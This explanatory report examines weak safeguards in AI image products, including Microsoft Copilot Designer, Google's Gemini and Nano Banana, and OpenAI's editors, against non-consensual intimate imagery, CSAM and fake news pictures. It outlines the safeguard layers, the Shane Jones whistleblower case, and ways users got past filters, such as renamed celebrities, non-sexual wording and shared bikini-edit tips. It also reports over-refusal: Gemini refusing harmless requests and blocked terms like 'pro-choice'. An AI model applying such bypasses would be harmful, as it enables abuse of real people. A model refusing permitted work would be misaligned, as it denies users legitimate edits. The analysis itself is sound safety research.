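# Why AI image products ship with weak safeguards when the abuse is foreseeable

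## How image safeguards work and what they are meant to stop

An image safeguard is any measure that keeps an AI image product from making or spreading pictures that its rules forbid. Some safeguards apply before anyone uses the product, such as a developer's choice of which pictures to train a model on. Others apply after a picture is made, such as closing the account of the person who made it. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which merged into SpaceX in 2026 and has since changed its name) have offered chatbots that make or edit images. People used several of these products to make sexualised pictures of real people and for other predictable abuse, and the companies tightened their safeguards afterwards. The weak protection at launch was partly a matter of commercial choices, which are hard to judge without knowing what the available safeguards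 can stop.

Most of the protection is outside the image model. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the same photo edits through two versions of Alibaba's Qwen image editor. The downloadable version, which runs on a user's computer, carried out every edit. The hosted version, which adds Alibaba's checks to the same model, blocked about 7% of the edits with a harmful purpose. Google's and OpenAI's hosted editors blocked more than 80% of them.

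### The forbidden pictures

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or undressed pictures of a real person made or shared without their consent. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, stress that the person must be real and identifiable, so a nude of an invented adult is not NCII. One common way to make NCII is nudification, editing a photo of a clothed person so that they appear undressed. The targets are often not famous. Mai and colleagues cite a study of nudification on the message board 4chan in which 55.8% of targets were not celebrities, up from 4.7% in earlier research.

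Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of minors, regardless of consent. Some jurisdictions include imagery that depicts no real child. The law of England and Wales covers photorealistic AI images, drawings and cartoons. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 2002 that the Constitution protects purely synthetic imagery unless it is obscene or shows a real, identifiable child.

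Companies also restrict deceptive pictures of public figures and hateful images, but these rules depend heavily on context. OpenAI, for instance, allows hateful symbols in a critical or educational setting. Yang and colleagues found that OpenAI's editor allowed 70.4% of the edits they tried on political images rated unsafe, while Google's allowed 34.8%. The treatment of safe and unsafe photos differed most for sexual images, probably because engineers have worked on detecting nudity for much longer.

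### Three kinds of product

In a text-to-image product, the user types a description and the model draws the people in it from what it learned in training. The people it can draw recognisably are mostly famous. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that ChatGPT's image model could often depict a public figure from a text prompt alone. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards.) Depicting a private person takes more work. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that an abuser can adapt a model to a particular person with three to ten photos, but usually needs access to the model's internal weights, which closed commercial products do not release.

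Photo editing removes that obstacle because the user supplies the face. Anyone with a picture online becomes a possible target. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a child on a school football team's web page.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the older process of making and sharing abusive images as four steps: find a capable tool, obtain a photo of the target, generate the image in private, and publish it somewhere else. On X, where users can call on xAI's chatbot Grok in a reply to someone's post, these steps become one public act. The tool is built into the site, the photo is often already there, and the output is itself a post. Nobody can intervene between generation and publication unless the company builds in a way to do so.

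### One request, layer by layer

A user might upload a photo of a colleague at a party and ask an editing product to change what she is wearing. The request may be innocent. Costume designers and people choosing a suit want edits like this, so a blanket ban would block a good deal of legitimate use.

Developers can first intervene at training, by removing sexual images or images of children from the data. NIST, the US standards agency, recommended such filtering in its 2024 report on synthetic content but warned that it may not be enough, because models can combine concepts they learned separately, such as clothed and nude adults, or children and adult sexual content. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automated ways of finding children in training data, and the best found 94% of them, which would leave millions of images in a dataset of billions. They then trained models on filtered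 data and measured how hard it was to make them produce a forbidden concept. Law and ethics ruled out testing on CSAM, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. At most 12 prompts were enough to produce one with high probability, although the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. It is uncertain how far this result carries over to abuse imagery. The filtering also made playgrounds and young women harder to generate. In the party photo example, filtering the training data cannot remove the colleague's face, because the user uploads it.

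The request next goes to the chat model. In OpenAI's 2025 design, this model is the first line of defence and can decline to start the image tool. It works from the conversation, which helps when the user has stated a purpose but much less when the wording is innocuous enough for a fashion catalogue.

An input filter then checks the request and the uploaded photo before any image is made. The crudest filter is a list of banned words, which, as NIST notes, cannot weigh several cues together and which users can get around by trial and error. Newer filters use classifiers, which are models trained to sort material into allowed and forbidden. Yang and colleagues found that even these depended far more on the text than on the picture. Google's editor blocked 87.1% of instructions with a harmful purpose but only 24.2% of neutral instructions applied to unsafe photos, and OpenAI's figures were similar.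 Harmful instructions were blocked at almost the same rate whether or not the photo was safe. OpenAI blocked one harmful instruction every time but allowed another a third of the time, although both had the same score on a standard moderation test, which suggests that particular words were setting off the filter.

That pattern matters for the party photo, where the instruction and the picture may each look harmless but be harmful together. OpenAI seems to have recognised the problem. *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, lists a combined analysis of photo and prompt to catch malicious edits, which the equivalent list in April did not include. Yang and colleagues tested an older and smaller OpenAI model, so their figures do not measure the effect of this addition.

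Some products also check who is in the photo. The simplest check is hash matching, which reduces an image to a compact digital fingerprint and compares it with a database of fingerprints of known CSAM. When OpenAI confirms a match, it rejects the upload, reports it to the US clearing house for child abuse reports and bans the account. Hash matching works well at scale, but *CaseLinker* (2026) points out that it cannot detect material that nobody has fingerprinted yet. The database has no entry for a newly generated image or for an ordinary photo that somebody is about to turn into abuse material. To detect new material, companies need classifiers like those the child-safety organisation Thorn describes in *Technical Innovation* (2025).

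OpenAI's 2025 product also sorted uploads into three groups: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult, and photorealistic child. It barred edits to photos in the last group. In OpenAI's own test, the classifier recognised 97% of the photorealistic children. About one in five of the images it labelled "child" showed something else, mostly because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. But the colleague at the party is an adult, so a correct label doesn't block edits to her photo, and the picture doesn't show whether she agreed to them. NIST says that consent, the defining feature of NCII, is not usually visible in the image. Companies can apply stricter rules to any photo of a real person, as OpenAI says it does for nudity and sexual content, but the protection then depends on how they define sexual content.

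The output classifier has to draw that line by examining the finished picture and blocking it if it breaks the rules. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives unusually clear figures on how this check and the prompt check work together. Among images that broke OpenAI's policies, all from prompts written to provoke violations, the image check caught 87.3%, the prompt check 77.2%, and the two together 96.1%. The prompt check caught about 69% of the images that the image check missed, which is below its overall rate of 77.2%, so the two checks tend to miss some of the same images. These figures cover every category of forbidden image, and OpenAI gives no separate rate for sexual edits of real people's photos.

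An output classifier can judge clear nudity more easily than swimwear, a tighter dress or a suggestive pose, because the same picture would be acceptable if the woman in it had asked for it. Fontana and colleagues found that abuse on X often happened through incremental changes to clothing, exposure and pose, and they recommend safeguards that consider the whole conversation instead of one image at a time.

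Once the picture exists, the remaining safeguards limit where it goes. Many companies attach invisible watermarks or metadata that record an image's AI origin. These help against political fakes, where the damage depends on people believing the picture, but do much less for NCII. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) points out that creators of this material often label it as fake themselves, and the person depicted suffers anyway. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes CSAM, explains in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that its analysts add realistic AI-made images to their hash list. Platforms can then use hash matching to block further copies. US law also requires platforms to act on valid removal requests for NCII within 48 hours. Both measures start only after somebody has found the picture. A company that runs both the image tool and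 the network could hold an edited photo of a real person back from public view, but the maker of a separate chatbot loses control when the user downloads the file.

The last measure is action against the account, which comes too late for the first victim but may deter further abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that offenders on some dark-web forums advise one another against using cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine to make CSAM, because they fear the company could trace them. They prefer freely downloadable models, which no company can monitor. The risk of being traced therefore seems to deter one cautious group. There is less reason to expect it to deter a teenager who alters a classmate's photo without grasping how serious it is, a kind of case that Thorn has documented. There is also little public information on enforcement. OpenAI's September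 2026 card mentions suspending accounts only in connection with biological misuse, though the company may well suspend them for other reasons.

### Harmful pictures and needless refusals

Each of these checks can fail by letting a forbidden picture through or by blocking a request that the rules allow, which researchers call over-refusal. Making a check stricter usually reduces the first error and increases the second. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for text-to-image models, found a rank correlation of 0.898 between how reliably models rejected harmful requests and how often they rejected harmless ones.

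OpenAI's 2025 system card shows that blocking more forbidden images can also mean refusing more permitted requests. In tests built from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system produce what it should not), the filters alone let through forbidden output in 4.5% of cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. When the chat model could also refuse requests, forbidden output fell to 2.9% and wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. On prompts meant to resemble everyday use, adding the chat model's refusals changed each rate by only 0.3 percentage points. Tests full of borderline requests therefore probably exaggerate how often a stricter filter would wrongly refuse ordinary users, and they may also exaggerate how much protection it would add.

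Over-refusal does harm, including to safety. Yang and colleagues found that Google's and OpenAI's editors refused about a fifth of requests to obscure or anonymise the sensitive parts of unsafe images, edits that would have reduced the harm. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, argued in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* for moving away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards rules aimed at real-world harm. The argument has some force. In the *OVERT* tests, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 struck a better balance than its rivals between refusing harmless requests and allowing harmful ones, which suggests that better filters can reduce one error without an equal rise in the other.

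The two errors also affect different people. A user whose request is needlessly refused knows at once and can complain or switch to a competitor. The woman in the party photo may not use the product and may never learn that the picture exists. A company that relies on customer feedback will therefore tend to hear about needless refusals first.

### What makes an abuse foreseeable

Earlier incidents, internal warnings, and outside predictions made before launch can each show that a company could have expected an abuse, but some are much stronger evidence than others.

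Earlier incidents are the easiest to establish. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, trace AI-made non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) back to December 2017, when Reddit users put celebrities' faces on nude bodies. By 2019, DeepNude, an app built to undress women in photos, had more than 95,000 active users. In 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 in Spain came forward as victims of similar apps. After these incidents, any developer of a photo editor should have expected some users to try to undress people with it. The incidents are weaker evidence that those users would succeed, since DeepNude was designed to undress people and a general chatbot has rules against it. A failure in a rival's chatbot, or in the company's own previous version, is much more relevant.

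Internal warnings include employee reports, red-teaming results and the company's own risk assessments. They help show what the company knew, rather than what it might have read in the news. But a company can expect an abuse without expecting its safeguards to fail. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its image model could, without safety controls, alter photographs in ways harmful to the people in them, but it was explaining the controls it had added. A test result showing that the controls did not work would be much stronger evidence that the company expected them to fail, if the result had reached someone who could have delayed the launch.

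Outside predictions come from researchers, charities and campaigners. The Internet Watch Foundation warned in 2023 and again in July 2024 that AI-made CSAM would grow in volume and realism. Its analysts identified 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. The count depends on what the analysts came across, but the direction of the forecast was clearly right. The forecast covered the technology as a whole, including the downloadable models that offenders prefer, so it gives any one company only general notice. A warning about a specific product or feature would count for more if it came before the release. Ding and colleagues mention advocates' alarm about the "spicy" and "erotica" modes that companies have begun adding to chatbots, but how much notice those warnings gave depends as much on their dates as on their content.

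## Microsoft's image generator and the engineer who reported its failures, 2023 to 2024

In October 2023, Microsoft added OpenAI's new image model, DALL·E 3, to its text-to-image tool, Bing Image Creator. Microsoft later renamed the tool Copilot Designer. It also offered the model in a separate free app, Microsoft Designer. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and depended on it for the model, but the two companies put different safeguards around it. OpenAI had tested the model for sexualised output and published the results, which gave Microsoft better notice of the risks than news about a rival would have.

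### What OpenAI found before release

OpenAI reported in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) that an early version of the model sometimes sexualised people in response to harmless requests. A description of a picnic or a surprised woman could produce a suggestive picture. This happened with both sexes, but most noticeably with women. Testers also found that users could get forbidden pictures by replacing a blocked word with an innocent one for something that looks the same. OpenAI concluded that checking the wording of requests would not be enough.

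OpenAI had relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures in the training data and relied on narrower filters for the worst material. The broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model worse at drawing them. Relaxing the filters reduced that bias and gave OpenAI more data, but it presumably also left in more suggestive pictures, which probably made the later checks more important.

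OpenAI then added safeguards at several points. ChatGPT could refuse a request or rewrite it, for example to remove a public figure's name. Classifiers and lists of banned terms checked the wording, and a new output classifier checked every picture for sexual content. The first version of this output classifier caught only one of 64 especially hard pictures, many of which were offensive only in a small area. The final version caught 50, after OpenAI trained it on pictures with small offensive patches pasted in and had it examine three parts of each picture instead of only the centre. False alarms on another set of pictures fell from 22.3% to 10.4%. When the classifier flagged a picture, the system ran the request again and steered the model away from sexual content.

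By launch, only 0.7% of prompts designed to draw out unintended sexual content still did so. OpenAI gave no equivalent figure for the early version, but the result was some reason to think the problem was under control, at least in OpenAI's own product. OpenAI took its examples from ChatGPT and noted that the protections there sometimes differed from those in the version for outside developers. It published no results for Microsoft's tool. It did thank the Bing team and Microsoft's safety teams for their help with safe deployment, so Microsoft very probably knew when it released the tool that harmless requests could produce sexual content. It is less clear whether Microsoft knew how often this still happened with its own safeguards in place.

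### The first reports to Microsoft

Users soon found ways around those safeguards. In October, Josh McDuffie, a Canadian artist, found wording that made Image Creator produce realistic pictures of mutilated politicians and members of ethnic minorities. He sent it to a new Microsoft programme that paid for reports of flaws. As The Washington Post reported in *Microsoft says its AI is safe* (2023), Microsoft rejected his submission twice because it did not meet its definition of a security vulnerability. The newspaper's columnist submitted the same wording and got the same rejection. He also filled in Microsoft's form for reporting harmful pictures and heard nothing for a week.

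Microsoft responded after the columnist called its head of communications. It conceded that it could have done more, and in early December it said that it had improved its filters. The exact prompt stopped working, but in late December a version with a few words changed still produced similar, less bloody pictures.

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft who did not work on the image generator, had meanwhile found another flaw by testing it in his spare time. On 1 December he told his managers that he could get past some of DALL·E 3's safeguards and make violent, disturbing pictures. They told him to also file a report in Microsoft's internal system for security incidents, where staff closed the case the same day. In their reply, which Jones gave to GeekWire for *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt to expose DALL-E 3 safety*, the staff wrote that they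 monitored threats to Microsoft's network and user accounts, that the problem he reported did not seem to affect either, and that he should try OpenAI's website.

Microsoft's staff had turned away both McDuffie and Jones for much the same reason. The people who received their reports dealt with computer security, and a harmful picture did not count as a security problem.

Jones reported the flaw through OpenAI's website on 9 December and, by his account, received no answer. On 14 December he published a letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, asking it to suspend DALL·E 3 in OpenAI's and other companies' products. He argued that OpenAI would probably have to retrain the model, because filters added afterwards could not make up for harmful material in the training data.

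Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board, so Jones told his managers about the letter. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete the letter immediately and would email him its reasons. Jones deleted it. In a later letter to Microsoft's board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), he wrote that the legal department had never spoken to him directly. He also did not know whether Microsoft had passed his earlier letter on to OpenAI's directors or had only wanted to avoid bad press.

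### The Taylor Swift images

In late January 2024, sexual AI-generated pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. NBC New York reported that they drew more than 27 million views in 19 hours before X suspended the account that had posted them. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced the pictures to 4chan and to a Telegram channel where people were using Microsoft Designer to make fake pictures of celebrities.

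Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found that 4chan users had spent weeks in daily contests to get past the filters on image generators, including Designer and OpenAI's DALL·E, according to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*. The pictures of Swift, who was not the group's most frequent target, appeared on 4chan in early January, then moved to Telegram and X.

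The evidence that the group used Microsoft's tool is stronger than the evidence that any particular picture came from it. NBC New York called the origin of the Swift pictures unclear and noted that they carried the watermark of an older website for fake celebrity nudes. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*, Microsoft said that it could not reproduce the pictures and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters for explicit content. It strengthened its checks on wording anyway. 404 Media then found that the group's methods, altering names and describing scenes without sexual terms, no longer worked. They had presumably worked before the change, which casts some doubt on Microsoft's statement about its filters, whichever tool made the Swift pictures.

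Microsoft's patch closed the known routes, but the group's members enjoyed looking for new ones. Graphika's analyst Cristina López G. said they treated each new restriction as another obstacle to beat, and on 30 January users were still asking one another for pictures of Swift. VentureBeat, in *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI*, cited Neil Turkewitz, a former recording-industry executive, who objected that measures aimed at celebrity fakes might leave less famous people exposed. This lack of protection mattered less in a text-to-image tool than it would in later products that edited users' photos. The problem also continued for celebrities. Grok produced videos of Swift in 2025, and Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) described a network that altered the company's AI services and resold access to people who could use them to make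 intimate images.

On 30 January, Jones wrote to two US senators, a congressman and the attorney general of Washington State. He told them that the Swift pictures were an example of the abuse he had feared and that Microsoft had known about the weaknesses. His December letter supports this only in part. In it he warned that people could get around DALL·E 3's filters, but he wrote about violent and disturbing pictures and their effect on children and victims of violence, not about sexual pictures of real people. Even so, Microsoft and OpenAI had received a specific warning about the filters roughly six weeks before the Swift pictures went viral.

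Both companies disputed that the flaw was real. Microsoft told GeekWire that it had investigated and confirmed that Jones's techniques did not bypass the filters in any of its image products, and that a senior product leader had passed his feedback to OpenAI. OpenAI said that it had investigated the report immediately and that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. But Jones had written on 14 December that the flaw could still be exploited. Both sides could be right if the filters changed between his tests and theirs, or if they meant different things by a bypass. Outsiders cannot easily check because Jones did not describe the technique in his public letters.

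Microsoft's defense of how it handled the report is weaker. It said it had recommended its internal channels so that it could test Jones's concerns before he went public. He had used one of them, and the staff there had closed the case within a day.

### The request to withdraw Copilot Designer

Jones's next complaint was mainly about pictures that users had not asked for. On 14 February, in a post on an internal forum, he asked Microsoft to temporarily withdraw Copilot Designer from public use. He reported that a plain request for a car accident had produced images of a woman kneeling in front of a car in her underwear and of several women in lingerie. Requests about abortion produced alarming scenes, and the tool would draw teenagers with assault rifles. He acknowledged that it was fairly good at catching widespread gun violence and blood.

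According to Jones, the post received more than 70,000 views, but the people in charge of the product may have seen few other complaints like it. He wrote that a senior leader for Copilot Designer had told him the Office of Responsible AI did not forward reports about the product to the product team. Reports to that office went to an email address shared by five employees, and senders received no tracking number. Jones also alleged that the Copilot team received more than 1,000 complaints a day and lacked the resources to investigate them all, as Engadget reported in *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*.

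On 6 March, Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and to a committee of Microsoft's board. He told the FTC that Microsoft had refused to withdraw the tool, add warnings to it, or raise its Android age rating from "Everyone" to 17 and over. Microsoft had meanwhile advertised Copilot during the Super Bowl as a product for anyone, anywhere. He sent the board more than 200 pictures as evidence and asked for independent investigations of the deleted letter and the marketing, and for a review of how the company handled reports about AI. He also contrasted Microsoft's response with that of Google, which had just suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people.

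Jones argued that Microsoft had known about the problem from the start, quoting OpenAI's account of harmless requests producing sexualised pictures. But that passage described the early version of the model, and he did not mention the 0.7% rate that OpenAI reported after its fixes. The quotation alone does not prove that Microsoft knew the fault remained when it released the tool. His own tests are better evidence, particularly because the broadcaster CNBC used the standard version of the product and reproduced nearly every kind of picture he described. Microsoft had examples from its own tool by mid-February at the latest.

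Jones's 200 pictures came from months of deliberate testing, so we can't tell from them how often an ordinary user would have seen one. If such pictures were rare, Microsoft could reasonably have decided not to withdraw the product. Keeping the "Everyone" rating is harder to justify, since changing it would have been easy and would have left the tool available to adults.

Microsoft replied that it appreciated Jones's work and had recommended its internal channels. It also said it had arranged for him to meet employees who worked on responsible AI, according to *Shane Jones*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

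Within days of the letters, Microsoft tightened the filters again. *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (The Decoder, 2024) reported that the tool now blocked several terms from Jones's examples, refused requests for children with assault rifles and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. But the tool still produced images of violent car crashes and Disney characters. *Microsoft censors Copilot AI prompts* (Stuff, 2024) confirmed that the blocks worked but found that the tool could still produce questionable pictures.

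Microsoft's blocked terms included "pro-choice" and "pro-life". A user who wanted an ordinary poster for either side now got a refusal, even though the problem was what the model added to the picture. OpenAI addressed that kind of problem more directly by rerunning flagged requests while steering the model away from sexual content.

### The same model in ChatGPT

In December, Jones had wanted OpenAI to withdraw DALL·E 3 everywhere. He later told O'Brien (2024), for *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, that DALL·E 3 was the core issue but that ChatGPT's safeguards already addressed many of the faults in Copilot Designer. If he was right about ChatGPT, Microsoft could have fixed much of its product without waiting for OpenAI to retrain the model.

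Other tests partly support him. When The Washington Post tried McDuffie's wording on OpenAI's own version of DALL·E 3, OpenAI blocked it. Microsoft did not explain why its product lacked the same protection.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, gave both products the same 40 requests for misleading election pictures, rewording them when the first attempt failed. Image Creator produced a realistic, misleading picture for 38% of the requests and ChatGPT Plus for 28%. Both blocked every picture of a candidate, so all of the failures were about voting. The gap is about four requests, too few to prove much. But ChatGPT Plus was the only tool tested that produced no realistic pictures until the researchers reworded their requests. The test did not cover sexual pictures, so it supports only the general point that ChatGPT handled straightforward requests better.

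OpenAI's tests suggest why the chatbot helped. Of 500 prompts from early users that were likely to produce public figures, ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image system's own checks stopped another 29.0%, and only 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure. ChatGPT thus made more than half of the refusals. Without it, the later checks would have caught some of the requests it refused, but they would have had many more to screen.

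Determined users could get around ChatGPT's safeguards. The 4chan contests targeted OpenAI's service too, and OpenAI later thanked Jones publicly for finding that ChatGPT would draw pictures from disguised versions of requests it refused in plain English. Microsoft therefore compares worst with OpenAI on failures that followed harmless requests, which are also the easiest to look for before release.

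### The product after 2024

Microsoft never took the image generator off the market. Jones was still working at Microsoft when AIWI wrote its case study. The FTC had confirmed receiving his letter, but AIWI found no public information on whether the agency or Microsoft's board had acted on his requests.

The tool has since changed a great deal. By November 2025, users of Bing Image Creator could choose between DALL·E 3, OpenAI's newer GPT-4o and Microsoft's own first image model, as Microsoft announced in *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025). A successor to Microsoft's model began to reach Copilot and Bing Image Creator in March 2026. A year earlier, Microsoft had relied almost entirely on OpenAI to generate images, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's MAI-Image-2 enters the top three AI image generators in the world* (2026). The failures that Jones and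 others found are therefore weak evidence about the current product. When a user picks one of Microsoft's own models, Microsoft is responsible for both the model and the filters.

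## Google's Gemini, from the 2024 pause to easy photo editing

When Jones asked Microsoft to withdraw its image generator, he pointed to Google, which had just stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people. Google's problem was nearly the opposite of Microsoft's. It had adjusted Gemini to show a wider range of people, which produced absurd pictures of the past, and Gemini was also refusing harmless requests. Eighteen months later, Google released a photo editor that would alter pictures of almost anyone, and users were soon turning photos of clothed women into bikini pictures.

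### The February 2024 failure

Google added image generation to Gemini at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, people were angry about its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about its apparent refusal to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on Thursday 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who oversaw Google's search and advertising businesses, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

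Raghavan described two faults. The first came from trying to serve users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may not want to see people of only one ethnicity, so Google tuned Gemini to vary the people it drew. But the tuning did not account for requests where variety was plainly wrong, so Gemini also varied the ethnicity of the people it drew when users asked for soldiers of Nazi Germany.

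The second fault, Raghavan wrote, was that over time the model became far more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive. He gave a white veterinarian with a dog as an example of a request that Gemini should have fulfilled. Google had tuned the feature to avoid problems seen in earlier image generators, including violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Raghavan did not explain what had made the model more cautious.

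Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before pictures of people returned, but he did not describe the testing done before the original launch. The errors in historical images would have been easy to find, since a tester only had to ask for people from a well-known period. The refusals may have been harder to catch, because an early test could have missed them if they built up gradually, as his account suggests.

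Google's pause was narrower than the withdrawal Jones wanted from Microsoft. It removed one category of picture and left the rest of the product running, so Microsoft also had the option of restricting its tool without taking it off the market. Google was also under pressure from its own users, who saw both faults at once and could complain in public.

### Photo editing and Google's rules on real people

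Google later let Gemini generate pictures of people again. In August 2025 it released an image model nicknamed Nano Banana, which could edit photos as well as create images from a description. Writing for Google in *Nano Banana 2*, Raisinghani (2026) said the model had become "a viral sensation", and the Gemini app grew quickly after the launch. Google then released Nano Banana Pro in November 2025, Nano Banana 2 in February 2026 and a lighter version in June. The newest image model listed in *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of reports on its models, is Nano Banana 2.1, from October 2026.

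In November, Google moved its image app, Google Pics, to the new model. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for more accurate edits* that the model was less likely to make changes the user had not asked for. That helps people tidy up family photos, but it presumably also helps someone who wants to alter a stranger's clothes while keeping her face convincing.

In 2024 Google tried to keep Gemini from depicting real people. A photo editor with that restriction would be nearly useless, because most users want to edit pictures of themselves and people they know. When Google added photo editing, it therefore had to separate acceptable edits of real people from abusive ones.

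Google has one set of rules for users and another for what Gemini should produce. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last changed in December 2024, prohibits users from creating NCII, sexually explicit content or deceptive impersonations, and from getting around safety filters. The mention of NCII was new, but Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the revision added no new prohibitions and did not change enforcement. Google had named the abuse eight months before it released Nano Banana, so it is unlikely to have been surprised that some users tried it.

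The rules for Gemini's output cover less. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, as in force in August 2026, prohibit the sexualisation of children, pornography, and sexual body parts shown "in an explicit manner". They do not mention consent or edits of real people's photos. A picture of an adult in a bikini is not explicit, so the nearest rule is the one against bullying and malicious attacks on individuals. Applying that rule requires some idea of why the user wants the picture.

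Google may also restrict the accounts of users who repeatedly break its rules. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page on enforcement lists using someone's image without their consent among the misuse that Google's automated systems and human reviewers look for.

### Safety tests in the model cards

Google's model cards, its equivalent of OpenAI's system cards, contain little evidence about how well Gemini distinguishes abusive edits from acceptable ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which covers Nano Banana Pro, says that specialist teams tried to find weaknesses, evaluators outside the development team did their own assessments, and Google held ethics and safety reviews before release. It gives no image results from any of this work, so a reader cannot tell how many forbidden requests the model fulfilled or whether anyone tested sexualised edits of real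 people.

The same card reports quality in detail, with Elo scores comparing the model with its predecessor and rivals in 16 categories. Elo is a rating system from chess that turns the results of head-to-head comparisons into a number. For editing characters, Nano Banana Pro scored 1,176 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 1 scored 1,016. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means people would prefer Google's result about 72% of the time.

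Before release, Google's evaluators ran a quality test of "virtual try on", which shows a person wearing different clothes. Google therefore knew that users would want to change what people in photos were wearing. It was a short step from there to testing what happened when a user asked to put someone else in a bikini. Google's testers may well have tried this, but the card has no result.

Google DeepMind's earlier *Imagen 4 Model Card*, from May 2025, was somewhat more informative. It listed explicit sexualisation and "over-sexualization" among the violations that Google tested for, and said that the model did as well as its predecessor or better. But it gave no rates, so readers could not judge how well the predecessor had done. The later card may give less detail because the reporting format changed, and the difference does not prove that Google tested less.

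The two cards that followed in 2026 kept the newer format. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the card for Nano Banana 2, refers readers to the card for the underlying language model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*. That card reports changes in safety scores, but they measure the text the model writes, including text about pictures, so they are not evidence about the pictures Nano Banana 2 makes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) added a quality test for edits that follow social media trends, but it also had no safety score for images.

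OpenAI's cards are also incomplete, but they give the share of forbidden pictures each check caught. Google's cards indicate only that the company had a testing process.

### Bikini edits

In December 2025, WIRED reported that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photos of clothed women into bikini pictures. Eight US senators summarised the findings the following month in their *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026). Users were exchanging tips on getting past the filters. In one case, in a Reddit community devoted to evading AI safeguards, a user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked for a bikini version, which another user soon supplied. Reddit later removed the community.

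The letter does not identify the chatbot that made that picture, and a handful of cases is too few to show how often Gemini or ChatGPT would have refused. The people involved were also practised at getting around filters. Still, the cases show that the safeguards on two leading products could fail to stop one of the most predictable abuses of a photo editor, and that users who got past them were telling others how.

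As with the party photo, the request and both pictures may each look harmless on their own. To catch the abuse, the product would have to compare the two pictures and check how much clothing the edit removed. It would then also refuse some people editing photos of themselves.

The senators wrote to the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, X, TikTok, Snap and Reddit. They asked whether the companies' definitions of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) covered suggestive pictures without nudity, and what they did about "virtual undressing" that stopped short of nudity. The questions were relevant to Google because its output guidelines depend on whether content is explicit. The model cards that Google published in February and June 2026, after the letter, still listed "sexually explicit content" and did not mention suggestive edits of real people. Google may have tightened its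 filters without changing the published list, and Gemini did refuse the requests in a Reuters test in 2026.

People who discover such a picture of themselves can use a Google form to report that someone used Gemini to create or alter their likeness without consent. They must be at least 18, have a personal Google account, live in a region where Google's selfie check is available, and upload a copy of the picture. If Google's automated system decides that Google's AI did not make the picture, the process ends there. If the complaint succeeds, the user who made the picture may lose their account, but the victim must separately request the picture's removal. Google does not report back on its investigation.

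The selfie check makes sense because without it people could file false complaints in someone else's name. The age limit is harder to defend because it excludes teenagers whose classmates have altered their photos, although these teenagers can still use Google's general reporting tools.

### False news pictures

Deceptive pictures of public figures were much easier to obtain. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested Nano Banana Pro within two weeks of its release. Its analysts chose 30 false claims that had spread in October and November 2025, with five each on health, US politics, European politics, the Middle East, Russian influence operations and major brands. They turned each claim into one short, plain request (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025, *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*).

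The model made a convincing picture for all 30 requests on the first attempt, including nine that involved public figures. The results included a Russian passport for Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and a news broadcast in which Donald Trump announced the end of tariffs on China. When NewsGuard asked for comment, Google asked to see the pictures but did not respond after receiving samples.

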